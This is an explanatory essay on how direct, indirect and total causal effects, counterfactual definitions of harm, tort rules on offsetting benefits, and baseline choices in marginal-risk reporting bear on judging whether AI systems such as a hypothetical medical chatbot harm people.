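# Direct and total effects in evaluating harm from AI systems

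## Direct, indirect and total effects

The total effect of something on an outcome is the whole difference it makes to that outcome, by every route. The direct effect is the part of that difference that does not pass through a named intermediate variable, and the indirect effect is the part that does. The standard examples come from medicine and hiring discrimination. The distinction matters for AI systems because one system can harm a person by one route and protect them by another. An assessor who studies one route can therefore reach the opposite verdict from an assessor who adds up all of them, even if both measured correctly.

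In a hypothetical case, a company offers a medical chatbot that gives good advice to people who describe their symptoms, such as what a rash probably is, how to take a medicine, or whether a fever can wait until Monday. Its users look after themselves better than they used to. But some of them stop seeing a doctor because they trust the chatbot's answers, and the doctor would have measured their blood pressure or felt a lump they never thought to mention. Does the chatbot harm its users?

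Someone who reads the conversations will probably say no, because they contain nothing objectionable. Someone who runs a clinic and sees the empty appointments may well say yes. A health minister will want to know whether users end up in better or worse health overall, and that depends on which of the two influences is stronger. These people could agree on all the facts and still give different answers, because each takes the question to be about a different effect.

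*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports on a Gallup poll of more than 5,500 US adults. Of those who had recently used AI for health information, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days, while 22% said it had helped them spot problems earlier. These figures don't show whether using AI left these people healthier or sicker.

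### Counterfactuals and causal diagrams

To say that the chatbot affects somebody's health is to compare two situations, of which only one comes about. Integrated Inferences' *Causal Models*, a textbook chapter, defines a causal effect as the difference between two things that might have happened. For one user of the chatbot:

total effect = her health with the chatbot − her health without it

Philosophers call such a comparison counterfactual, because at least one side of it is contrary to fact.

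Estimating how much care people miss because of AI requires considering what they would have done without it. In a 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, 58% of the adults who had used AI for advice on their physical health said that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The remaining 42% cannot all be counted as care lost to AI, because some of those people would not have seen a doctor anyway. In the same poll, 19% of the people who had used AI for health advice gave as a major reason that they could not afford a provider, and 18% that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Gallup's wording, reproduced in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information*, is better suited to the purpose because Gallup asks about a provider "you otherwise would have seen", although respondents can only guess at what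 they would otherwise have done.

A causal diagram shows the routes by which one thing affects another. It has a name for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. The chatbot needs three names and three arrows, which make two routes:

chatbot → health

chatbot → doctor visits → health

Doctor visits are a mediator here because the chatbot changes them and they in turn change health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines the arrows in terms of interventions. To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. The arrow from chatbot to health means that, with doctor visits set at some level, giving or withholding the chatbot would still change a user's health. A missing arrow means that no such influence exists. The arrows don't show an effect's sign or size, so the drawing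 looks the same whether the chatbot does more good than damage or the reverse.

Two thought experiments separate the routes. In the first, a user has the chatbot but sees the doctor exactly as often as she would have without it. Any difference in her health, compared with having no chatbot, is the direct effect. In the second, she doesn't have the chatbot but sees the doctor only as often as she would have with it. The resulting difference, against the same baseline, is the indirect effect. In the invented case, the direct effect is good for her and the indirect effect is bad. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) turned thought experiments of this form into exact definitions. Mediation analysis, the statistical study of such routes, now relies on these definitions.

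The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect when the two routes work independently of each other, but often they don't. Of the Americans in the Gallup survey who had used AI for health information, 46% said it made them more confident in talking to a provider, and that confidence is useful mainly to people who still see one. When the value of the advice depends on the visits, the total can't be neatly divided into one share for each route. *Path-Specific Effects* (Weinberger, 2019) explains this for the general case.

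### What a randomised trial measures

Suppose a health service tosses a coin for each of several thousand patients to decide who gets the chatbot, and compares the health of the two groups a year later. Age, income, a nervous disposition and anything else that ordinarily affects who uses a chatbot have no influence on who gets it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains, such background conditions should be equally common in both groups if the trial is large enough, so a difference in average health reflects the chatbot's effect.

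The researchers in this trial don't interfere with doctor visits. If the chatbot leads patients to skip the doctor, their missed diagnoses count in the chatbot group's results, along with the benefits of its good advice. The trial therefore measures the average total effect across patients, but not how much of it comes directly from the advice and how much from changes in doctor visits.

That average depends on the habits of the people studied. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin for it. The aspirin may itself act on the disease or change how the drug works. The drug's total effect measures whether it benefits patients who keep using aspirin as they do now. To decide whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during the treatment, doctors need to know the drug's effect with aspirin and its effect without it. Likewise, a trial of the chatbot among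 people who have a family doctor is a poor guide to its effect in a place where hardly anyone has one, since there are few visits there to lose.

An analyst can also miss the total effect afterwards by comparing only patients who saw the doctor equally often. That comparison may seem fairer, but it leaves out any effect that works through doctor visits. Weinberger retells an example by the philosophers Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober that shows the mistake. One person calls another, the phone rings, and the other person picks it up. Among occasions when the phone is ringing, whether this particular caller is on the line makes no difference to whether the other person answers. Yet the call did have an effect, by making the phone ring.

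### The contraceptive pill

The best-known case of two opposed routes concerns the contraceptive pill. In 1976 Germund Hesslow offered it as a counterexample to the theory that causes raise the probability of their effects. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, through a chemical that they produce in the blood. Pregnancy is also a significant cause of thrombosis, and the pill is very good at preventing pregnancy. As Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, tells the story, among fertile, sexually active women who are under 35, do not smoke and are otherwise at low risk, the pill lowers the probability of thrombosis overall. So it seems right to say that the pill causes thrombosis, and also right to say that it prevents it. (Manufacturers have since largely removed the harmful influence. The example concerns the pills of its time.)

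The signs are the opposite of the chatbot's. The pill does its damage by the direct route and its good through the mediator.

Hitchcock (2001), in *A Tale of Two Effects*, resolved the apparent contradiction by distinguishing component effects from net effects, much as Newtonian physics distinguishes the individual forces acting on a body from their sum. The pill has one component effect on thrombosis through the blood and another through pregnancy, and its net effect for these women is protective. The net effect is the same as the total effect, and a component effect is the effect along one route. Holding pregnancy fixed isolates the harmful component. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* notes that the pill then raises the probability of thrombosis both among women who become pregnant and among women who do not.

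Hitchcock denies that either the net effect or the component effect better deserves the word "cause", and uses two examples to show that people need both. In the first, Carla, who is sexually active and could easily become pregnant, refuses the pill because it causes thrombosis. This is a mistake, because her risk of thrombosis is greater without the pill, and the net effect is what matters for her decision. In the second, the public asks a manufacturer for a safer pill, and the manufacturer replies that its pill already prevents thrombosis. Hitchcock calls this reply sophistry. The component effect matters here because a better pill might eliminate it and still prevent pregnancy. It is harder to decide which of the two effects an assessor should attribute to an AI system, and people disagree about it.

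Weinberger argues that philosophers long misunderstood what kind of fact it is that the pill affects thrombosis in two ways. In the debate of the 1980s, Nancy Cartwright held that the overall figure mixes women in whom the pill had worked differently, and that one has to sort them by what actually happened in each. Eells granted that thrombosis might come about by different routes in individual women, but replied that the women could still all be alike as far as general claims about the pill are concerned. He denied that the pill affects thrombosis in two ways, as a general claim, in any population. On Weinberger's reading, both tied the two routes to variation among women.

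Weinberger ties them to the structure of the routes instead. If a thousand women were alike in every respect, the pill would still act on the blood of each and lower her chance of pregnancy. We could still ask what any one woman's risk of thrombosis would be if she took the pill but her chance of pregnancy stayed where it would have been without it. The answer depends on how thrombosis responds to the pill and to pregnancy, and it doesn't require any differences between the women. This also fills a gap in Hitchcock's account, which treated component and net effects as two separate concepts and gave no rule for the level at which to hold pregnancy fixed. Weinberger, building on Pearl, defines the effect along a route as the change that would follow if the pill's influence travelled by that route alone, and can then work out what each route contributes to the total.

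The same confusion can arise with the chatbot. The diagram shows two routes by which it can affect the same user. A user who drops her doctor still gets the good advice, so her health may be better or worse overall. The claim that the chatbot helps users who keep their doctors and harms those who drop them is about differences between people. It may be true, but the diagram does not show it. The distinction is clearest when a trial finds no average effect on health. Every user might gain from the advice exactly what she loses by missing visits, leaving nobody worse off. Or half the users might gain and the other half lose as much. The average is zero in both cases, and a randomised experiment, as Hitchcock points out about smoking and lung cancer, does not reveal whether a cause acts in the same direction on everyone.

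### "Direct" is relative to the diagram

An arrow in a causal diagram represents a direct effect, meaning that the influence passes through no other variable in that diagram. Directness therefore "is relative to a variable set", as the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causal Models* puts it. In everyday speech a direct effect is an immediate or obvious one, and perhaps one for which somebody is to blame, but the technical term implies none of this.

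In the diagram above, the direct effect covers everything the chatbot does to health except through doctor visits. If we add a variable for whether users take their medicines properly, the part of the benefit that comes from properly taken medicines becomes indirect. Adding diet and sleep shrinks the direct effect further. If we added everything users think and do after reading the advice, there would probably be no direct effect left, because reading text doesn't lower blood pressure by itself. If we instead removed doctor visits and left a single arrow from chatbot to health, the entire effect, including the harm from missed diagnoses, would be direct.

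The same is true of the pill. Weinberger deliberately leaves the blood chemical out of the diagram, so the harmful route appears as one direct arrow. If the diagram included the chemical, that route would also have a mediator.

Choosing different mediators doesn't change the total effect. An assessor has to name the outcome and the alternative to state a total effect, and must also name the mediators to state a direct one. "The chatbot does no direct harm" is therefore incomplete without all three. Such a claim is also easy to abuse, because a developer can remove harm from the direct effect by naming the variable that carries it as a mediator, which makes the harm indirect without reducing it.

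### A provisional definition of harm

For now, harm can be defined using the same comparison as the total effect. A system harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been in a stated alternative. On this definition, the chatbot harms a user if its effects, taken together, leave her worse off; lowering her health through one route is not enough. The alternative has to be stated because the verdict can depend on it. A user might be better off with the chatbot than with none, but worse off than with one that told her to keep her appointments.

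The definition is provisional because it gives an awkward answer in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an assassin who slips a weak poison into a king's drink, giving him a 30% chance of dying. If she hadn't, her associate would have used a stronger poison with a 70% chance of killing him. The king drinks and dies. The total effect of the assassin's act was to lower the king's chance of death from 70% to 30%, but few people would conclude that she did him no harm. The harm appears when we consider only the effect through her own poison. If we hold fixed the fact that the associate did nothing, her poison raised the king's chance of death from almost zero to 30%.

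## Which effect should count as the system's harm

The assassin made the king safer overall, but most people would still say that she harmed him. Similarly, suppose an AI company releases a chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a week before a competitor would have released a worse one to the same people. Fewer of them fall ill than would have otherwise, but some fall ill because they followed this chatbot's advice. The company can truthfully say that the total effect was good, but its injured users would also be right that the advice made them ill and that the competitor's plans are irrelevant.

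### The case for the direct effect

One argument for the direct effect is that it is stable across places. Pearl gives this reason for studying the contraceptive pill's direct effect on thrombosis. The pill's action on the blood is biological and doesn't depend on whether a woman is married or how likely she is to become pregnant, whereas the total effect depends on both. Researchers who measure the direct effect in one society can therefore expect it to apply in another. Likewise, the chatbot gives the same advice about a rash in a town with ten doctors as in a town with none, although the number of visits it can displace is very different.

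This argument is weaker for software than for the pill. Pearl points out that the direct effect is independent of the mediator's level only in linear systems, where each variable adds its own fixed contribution. Advice to ask for a particular blood test helps only people who see a doctor, so even the direct effect differs between the two towns. A company can also replace the model behind its chatbot overnight, whereas the way blood clots stays the same.

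Another consideration is what a developer can do about a harm, since it can rewrite the chatbot's answers but can't open clinics. The manufacturer of Pearl's headache-causing drug is also interested in a single route, because it wants to know whether the drug would still work without causing headaches. A trial in which everybody takes the same dose of aspirin wouldn't settle this, because after the redesign people will still take aspirin for other reasons and in varying amounts. The manufacturer needs to know the drug's effect when each patient takes as much aspirin as she would have taken without the drug. Similarly, a developer who wants to stop the chatbot from putting people off their doctors needs to know how much good the advice does to people who see their doctors as often as they did before.

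But that developer is planning to change the indirect route. It could have the chatbot remind users to keep their appointments, or stop it from reassuring anyone who describes a lump. So a developer can change indirect effects as well as direct ones, and a developer that disclaims responsibility for its users' reactions may be able to influence them.

The argument with the most moral force is that a benefit by one route doesn't excuse an injury by another. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give an example in which Alice hacks Bob's credit card and steals from him, and Eve, who feels sorry for him, gives him the same amount. The theft has no total effect on Bob's wealth, because it also prompted the gift, but Richens and colleagues maintain that Alice harmed him by the full amount. A total effect of zero doesn't help anyone who wants to punish Alice in proportion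 to what she took or reward Eve for what she gave.

The example is persuasive partly because the benefit came from somebody else. The answer is less clear when one product both helps and damages the same person, and she can't have the benefit without the damage. For example, few people would say that a surgeon harmed a patient by cutting her open to remove her appendix.

### The case for the total effect

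The people affected experience the total effect. A woman whose tumour goes undiagnosed because she stopped seeing her doctor is just as ill as a woman whom the chatbot told to ignore hers. The provisional definition of harm, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, also concerns the total effect. Richens and colleagues describe this account as the most widely accepted.

The total effect is also the relevant one when deciding whether to deploy a system. A health service considering the chatbot can adopt it or not, but it can't get the good advice without the missed appointments. If it decides by the direct effect, it may adopt a system that leaves patients in worse health, or turn down one that would have improved it, as Hitchcock's Carla did when she refused the pill.

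The total effect also includes harm that comes through users' reactions, which with AI systems may matter more than anything in the output. For example, drivers might read their phones because their driver-assistance system brakes sooner than any human could. Testing the brakes wouldn't reveal the resulting crashes. Similarly, grading a chatbot's answers couldn't have revealed that some of Gallup's respondents had skipped visits to a provider.

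Naming more mediators doesn't shrink the total effect, but choosing a different world for comparison can. The company with the dangerous chatbot got a favourable result by comparing its release with a world in which the competitor went ahead. Choosing the comparison world is a problem in itself, but even when everyone agrees about what would have happened otherwise, the total effect gives strange results when one threat forestalls another.

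### Alice, Bob and Eve

Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces a result that another would otherwise have produced. In the version that Richens and colleagues analyse, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, so Eve, who would otherwise have robbed him a moment later, does nothing. Bob scores 1 if he ends up with his clubs and 0 if he doesn't, so here he scores 0.

To calculate the total harm, we remove Alice's robbery and let everything else change as a result. Eve then robs Bob, so he still scores 0, and by this measure Alice has done him no harm.

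To calculate the direct harm, we suppose that Alice doesn't rob Bob and that Eve still does nothing, as she in fact did. Bob then keeps his clubs and scores 1, so the direct harm is 1. This would never have happened, since Eve was ready to act if Alice didn't. The calculation is useful because it excludes the effect of Alice's robbery on Eve and measures only what Alice herself did to Bob.

Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob, so the direct calculation matches their judgement. Richens and colleagues then test both calculations on two cases in which Alice prevents something worse. They adapted these cases from a problem raised by the philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg.

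In the marketplace case, Bob has $2. Alice, a thief, notices that Eve, a more effective thief, is also following him. Alice moves first and takes $1. Eve would have taken $2, but Bob realizes that someone has robbed him and calls for the police, so Eve gives up.

In the shooting case, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, but she can see Bob and has a gun. Alice shoots Bob, and he dies painlessly.

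Bob's outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases. He scores 2 if he keeps all his money or survives, 1 if he loses $1 or dies painlessly, and 0 if he loses everything or dies under torture. The two diagrams also have the same arrows, since in each case Alice acts because Eve is there, and Alice's act stops Eve.

| Case | Bob's actual score | Score if Alice does nothing and Eve acts | Score if Alice does nothing and Eve still holds back | Total harm | Direct harm |
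|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf clubs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Marketplace | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 (a benefit of 1) | 1 |
| Shooting | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 (a benefit of 1) | 1 |

The marketplace and the shooting have identical rows, yet people tend to judge them differently. Alice harmed Bob in the theft but arguably not in the shooting, where she spared him something much worse. A formula based only on the arrows and the scores therefore can't produce both verdicts. Always using the total effect would miss the harm in the marketplace, while always using the direct effect would find harm in the shooting.

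Richens and colleagues conclude that people ask a different question in each case. In the marketplace, people want to know what the robbery did to Bob apart from its influence on Eve. In the shooting, they want to know how Bob fared overall, since Alice fired because of how the shot would affect Eve's plans. The shooting is still harmful if one asks only about its direct effect. Richens and colleagues therefore see "no unambiguous answer to the question 'did Alice harm Bob'" until someone specifies which harm they mean.

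This seems right, but it doesn't explain how to tell which question a case raises. Alice the thief also acts because of Eve, whose presence makes her hurry. The cases differ in Alice's motive, which is to spare Bob in one and to get his dollar before it is gone in the other. The causal diagram doesn't show motives, so the assessor has to make a moral judgement before choosing the calculation. The diagram would be the same for two AI companies that release the same flawed model before a competitor releases a worse one, even if one company wants to protect the public and the other wants to win customers.

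There is also reason to distrust the intuitions themselves. Richens and colleagues cite psychological research by Waldmann and Dieterich in which people more readily attributed harm to someone who caused it directly than to someone who caused it as a side effect. Waldmann and Dieterich called this tendency "intervention myopia", which suggests that they did not consider it reliable.

A defender of the total effect can also reply that Alice wronged Bob without harming him. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) takes this distinction from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A harm is a setback to somebody's interests, a wrong is unjust treatment, and either can occur without the other. Stealing golf clubs is unjust whether or not another thief is waiting to take them. Perhaps people who insist that Alice did something to Bob mean only that she wronged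 him.

### A single definition of harm

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case for which this reply won't work. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. The heart attack made no difference to whether Batman died, and it can't treat anybody unjustly, but it still seems to have harmed him.

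Beckers and colleagues, one of whom had attended a talk by Richens on the subject, wanted one definition that would cover all such cases. On their definition, an action or event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome leaves her below a default level of wellbeing, which the assessor sets to suit the context.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

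They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have left her even worse off.

The definition of harm depends mostly on what "caused" means. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's account of actual causation, meaning causation of one particular event by another. To test whether an action caused an outcome, we imagine the alternative action while holding any other facts we choose as they actually were. If the outcome changes for some choice of facts, the action was a cause. In Batman's case, one fact is that the cannonball didn't kill him, since he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and take away the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive.

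The same procedure applies to the golf clubs. If we hold fixed that Eve didn't rob Bob and remove Alice's robbery, Bob has his clubs. If the default is that people keep their own property, the harm is strict, because without Alice he would have been no worse off than he was. In the marketplace and the shooting, the same procedure gives harm that isn't strict, because Eve would have done something worse. So the definition doesn't separate those two cases either, unless the assessor gives them different defaults, for instance by arguing that a man in Eve's power can't expect to survive.

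Beckers and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle it will hit in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures the driver. If the car had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. They score no injury as 1, the fence as 0.5 and the collision as 0. If the default is no injury, the car harmed the driver but did not strictly harm him. From the same scores, the total effect of steering into the fence, compared with doing nothing, is a benefit of 0.5. The direct effect, holding fixed that no collision occurred, is a harm of 0.5.

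The driver claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If the model includes an alert as a third option and he is right about his driving, the harm becomes strict. Beckers and colleagues don't say who is right, but their definition shows that the manufacturer and the driver disagree about which alternatives were available. Evidence about reaction times could help settle that.

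The two groups have criticised each other in some detail. Beckers and colleagues' most important objection is that Richens and colleagues let the assessor choose which routes to count without explaining how, which gives her more freedom to reach the verdict she prefers. They also object to comparing every action with a default action, because the default is then compared with itself and can never count as harmful. If following clinical guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them and sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction would not count as having harmed the patient.

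Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply moral approval, so an assessor can compare the treatment with no treatment and find the harm. They say that medical researchers also have to choose which routes to include. The definition of a treatment effect doesn't determine that choice or which treatments to compare, and nobody considers this a defect in the definition.

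Beckers and colleagues' own best counterexample to their definition involves a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier dead. The definition permits us to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire, while allowing the second to respond to a rescue. Then neither fires and the soldier lives, so the officer harmed him by staying on the bank. That is hard to accept. The total harm is zero, because the soldier would have died either way, and the direct harm is also zero if both snipers' actions are held fixed. Harm appears only if we hold the first sniper's action fixed and let the second's change.

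The default level of wellbeing is also a problem. In the stolen money example, if Alice took $100 and Eve replaced it, Bob again has his original $1. If the default is $1, he isn't below it, so no one has harmed him under the definition. To recover the full $100 of harm, the assessor would have to set the default at $101 or more, which Bob had no reason to expect. Richens and colleagues also consider the definition impractical for large models, because it requires a search through every alternative action and every set of facts to hold fixed. But Beckers and colleagues expect real disputes about harm to need only a few variables.

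The soldier example is a good reason not to let a formula choose what to hold fixed. The complaint that this gives the assessor too much freedom is still fair, but it also applies to Beckers and colleagues, who leave the default wellbeing and the list of alternatives to the assessor. In an assessment of an AI system, the simplest protection is for the assessor to state which routes count, and why, before looking at the results. This guards against a developer deciding afterwards that users' reactions don't count, which is the kind of choice Beckers and colleagues worried about.

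### How the law draws the line

Courts have long had to decide whether to reduce the damages people owe for injuring somebody when they also did some good at the same time. In the United States, courts usually start from section 920 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. Broadly, a court deducts a benefit from the damages if the benefit and the harm affected the same interest of the victim.

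In *Offsetting Benefits*, Porat and Posner (2014) find the law unclear and the courts inconsistent. They give the example of a Ponzi scheme whose organiser makes small payments to a victim but never returns the principal. The payments and the loss are both money, so the same-interest rule favours deducting the payments from the loss. If a chatbot saved a user $500 in fees but caused her to lose the sight in one eye, the rule would presumably allow no deduction. The rule is harder to apply if the chatbot cleared up her rash but led her to miss a tumour, because her health could be treated as one interest or several. The rule amounts to using the total effect within each interest without adding across interests.

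Porat and Posner propose a different test. They would deduct a benefit if it would not have existed without the wrongdoing and no harm to a third party offsets it. This test is strict on the chatbot's developer if the developer's fault was to leave out a warning that users should keep seeing their doctors. The good advice would have existed with the warning too, so the developer couldn't deduct its benefit. Porat and Posner add that courts should consider how deductions affect people's incentives to take care, and that difficulties of measurement and causation are grounds for refusing deductions in many cases.

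Scholars have debated a similar question about risks. Suppose someone must choose between an action with a 10% chance of causing a $5,000 loss and one with a 10% chance of causing a $4,000 loss. Choosing the first is negligent, but it adds only $100 to the expected loss ($500 − $400). If the loss occurs, courts ordinarily award all $5,000, so the expected payment is $500, five times the risk that the negligence added. Under a principle of offsetting risks, the court would credit the injurer with the risk avoided and award $1,000, for an expected payment of $100. This would essentially base damages on the total effect of the negligent choice. *Offsetting Risks in Tort Law* (Shmueli, 2009) discusses the theoretical and practical difficulties of the idea.

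Tort law also limits liability by how the harm came about. Under section 29 of the Restatement (Third), injurers are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. If a company carelessly releases a chatbot that gets drug doses wrong, it can be held liable to a user who takes a wrong dose, but not to one who trips over her charging cable while reading the answer, even though she wouldn't have fallen without the chatbot. Porat argues that courts should drop this limit because they take all foreseeable risks into account when they decide how careful a person should have been. *Maligned Misalignments* (Green and Gilead, 2024) replies to that proposal.

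In US environmental review, agencies must decide which effects to count before any damage has occurred. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to report on the significant environmental effects of projects that they build, fund or approve. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Board studied how building and running the line would affect wetlands, air and wildlife, but it didn't fully analyse the effects of extra drilling in the Basin or extra refining on the Gulf Coast. Yet it estimated that the additional oil could produce greenhouse gases equal to between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world's emissions. The upper figure is about what Sweden emits.

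An appeals court ruled that the Board should have studied the drilling and refining more closely. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Writing for five justices, Justice Kavanaugh held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even if those projects are foreseeable and would not happen without the one under review. He added that run-off from a project may count even if it harms fish many miles downriver.

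The opinion calls effects like the run-off "indirect", meaning only that they happen later or further away. In a causal diagram, the run-off and the drilling are both mediators between the railway and the environment. The majority did not exclude indirect effects in that sense, but it cut off the routes that pass through somebody else's separate project. Richens and colleagues do something similar when they block the route through Eve.

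Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. She reasoned that the Board had no legal power to refuse the railway over what other people would do with the oil, so studying those effects could not have changed its decision. On this reasoning, an agency must examine more of a harm when it has more power to prevent it. One Board member had dissented from the approval because he believed the Board did have the power to refuse.

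In April 2025, shortly before the ruling, the Trump administration rescinded the rules on which the appeals court had relied, as the law firm Sive, Paget & Riesel's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Federal Agency Review Under NEPA* notes. The environmental consultancy ESA's *Did SCOTUS Just Put NEPA on Ice* (2025) notes that the rescission also removed the definitions of "indirect" and "cumulative" effects, and predicts that reviews will focus almost entirely on direct effects.

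*Seven County* is weak support for ignoring the total effect of an AI system. It concerns what a court can force an agency to study, which Justice Kavanaugh distinguishes from what an agency should do as good policy. His line would also be hard to apply to a chatbot. An oil company's decision to drill is a separate project, but a chatbot's advice can affect a user's health only if she decides to act on it. An assessor who excluded every effect that depends on another person's choice would leave out the chatbot's benefits as well as the missed appointments.

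### Matching the effect to the decision

The legal rules differ partly because they serve different decisions, and an assessor of an AI system can use the same principle.

| Decision | Effect to estimate | Main point of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to deploy the system | The total effect, compared with what would happen without it | Whether benefits can make up for injuries |
| How to redesign it | The effect along the route that the redesign would change | Whether a change to one route will alter the others |
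| What to advise users to do | The direct effect at each level of the mediator, such as with and without doctor visits | Whether users will follow the advice |
| How much compensation to pay | The harm that resulted from the wrongful risk, less any benefits the law allows | Which benefits to deduct |
| Whom to blame | The effect of the agent's own act, with others' actions held as they were | Whether a causal effect can settle blame |

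Using the total effect for deployment is the least controversial of these choices, but it can still be disputed. Richens and colleagues mention the medical principle "first, do no harm", which puts a doctor's duty not to harm patients above the duty to benefit them. Someone who applies that principle to AI systems will want to see the harms separately even if the total is favourable, and may reject a system that injures some users in order to help more of them.

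After a redesign, the developer should estimate the total effect again. A chatbot that urges every user to see a doctor would block the harmful pathway, but people might stop consulting it and lose its good advice.

Compensation is contested even within the law, as the disagreement over deductions shows. Most of the rules described above require knowing which benefits went to which interest and which harms came from the careless part of the design, so an assessor who knows only the total effect can't apply them.

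Blame is the hardest to match with any effect. Direct harm gives the expected answer for Alice the thief, but the shooting shows that an agent can do direct harm for a good reason. Diberardino and colleagues describe an automated system that justifiably selects an employee for a layoff, which may seriously harm her without anyone having wronged her. They also describe software that sets radiation doses for cancer patients, where the radiation damages the patient's body without the patient necessarily being wronged. Whether anyone is to blame in these cases depends on whether the decision was justified, which a causal estimate alone cannot establish.

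## Choosing the baseline for comparison

A health service that bases its decision on a chatbot's total effect still has to specify what the world would be like without the chatbot, because the effect is undefined without that comparison.

Suppose 10,000 people use the medical chatbot for a year, and 50 of them suffer a serious illness that a doctor could have caught earlier. The table gives invented figures for the same 10,000 people in five scenarios without the chatbot.

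| Baseline | Late diagnoses in that world | Effect of the chatbot | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 60 | 10 fewer | Are users better off than before AI existed? |
| Whatever tools people would otherwise use today | 48 | 2 more | What will change if the health service adopts it? |
| A competitor's chatbot | 45 | 5 more | Which of the two should a buyer choose? |
| The developer's previous model | 55 | 5 fewer | Was the update an improvement? |
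| A nurse answering the same questions | 30 | 20 more | Should the chatbot replace the nurse? |

All five results are correct, so the developer and a nurses' union could both truthfully cite them, the developer to advertise that its chatbot prevents ten late diagnoses and the union to object that it causes twenty.

For the decision to adopt, the relevant baseline is what patients would otherwise use. If the health service declines the chatbot, its patients will use a search engine or another provider's chatbot rather than go without AI. This baseline changes over time. When competitors improve, an unchanged chatbot looks worse than it did a year earlier. A minister who wants to know whether AI as a whole has been good for patients needs a comparison with no AI, although no single hospital can choose that option.

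The comparison with a nurse is fair only if patients would otherwise have seen one. The people in the KFF poll who turned to AI because they could not afford a provider might otherwise have seen nobody. The result also depends on which human the assessor picks, since a nurse with two minutes per patient will miss more than a specialist with an hour. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparisons between AI and people mean little unless researchers choose and describe the human baseline more carefully.

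### Marginal risk

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to choose a baseline for catastrophes that haven't happened, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon. Many have published safety frameworks, policies on how they will assess such risks and which safeguards they will apply. In these frameworks, they increasingly rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds relative to a baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk, with no baseline subtracted.

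*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), treats marginal risk as a sensible measure in general. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. It is easier to test whether novices get further with a model than without it, though the result doesn't establish how likely an attack is.

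Measuring marginal risk also avoids blaming a model for what people could already do without it. For example, withholding a model that only repeats what is in a library doesn't protect anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model does more than replace existing tools that are similarly effective.

European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, on the principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But that principle compares a new train with good existing trains, whereas an AI company that uses marginal risk may compare its model with the least carefully developed one on the market. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

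### Baselines before and after AI

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. The name is approximate, since chatbots already existed then. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

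The choice of baseline matters more as models improve. Suppose several models can each guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Each model adds a serious risk relative to a pre-AI baseline, but only the first one released does relative to a post-AI baseline, because the later models give the novice nothing new.

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' policies and found that the policies don't consistently specify which baseline they use. A single document can use both baselines. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. But when OpenAI's internal advisory group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI can therefore classify a model as dangerous by comparison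 with 2021 and its safeguards as adequate by comparison with today's market. These judgments are compatible because they concern different questions, but a reader who sees only "marginal risk" can't tell which comparison OpenAI made.

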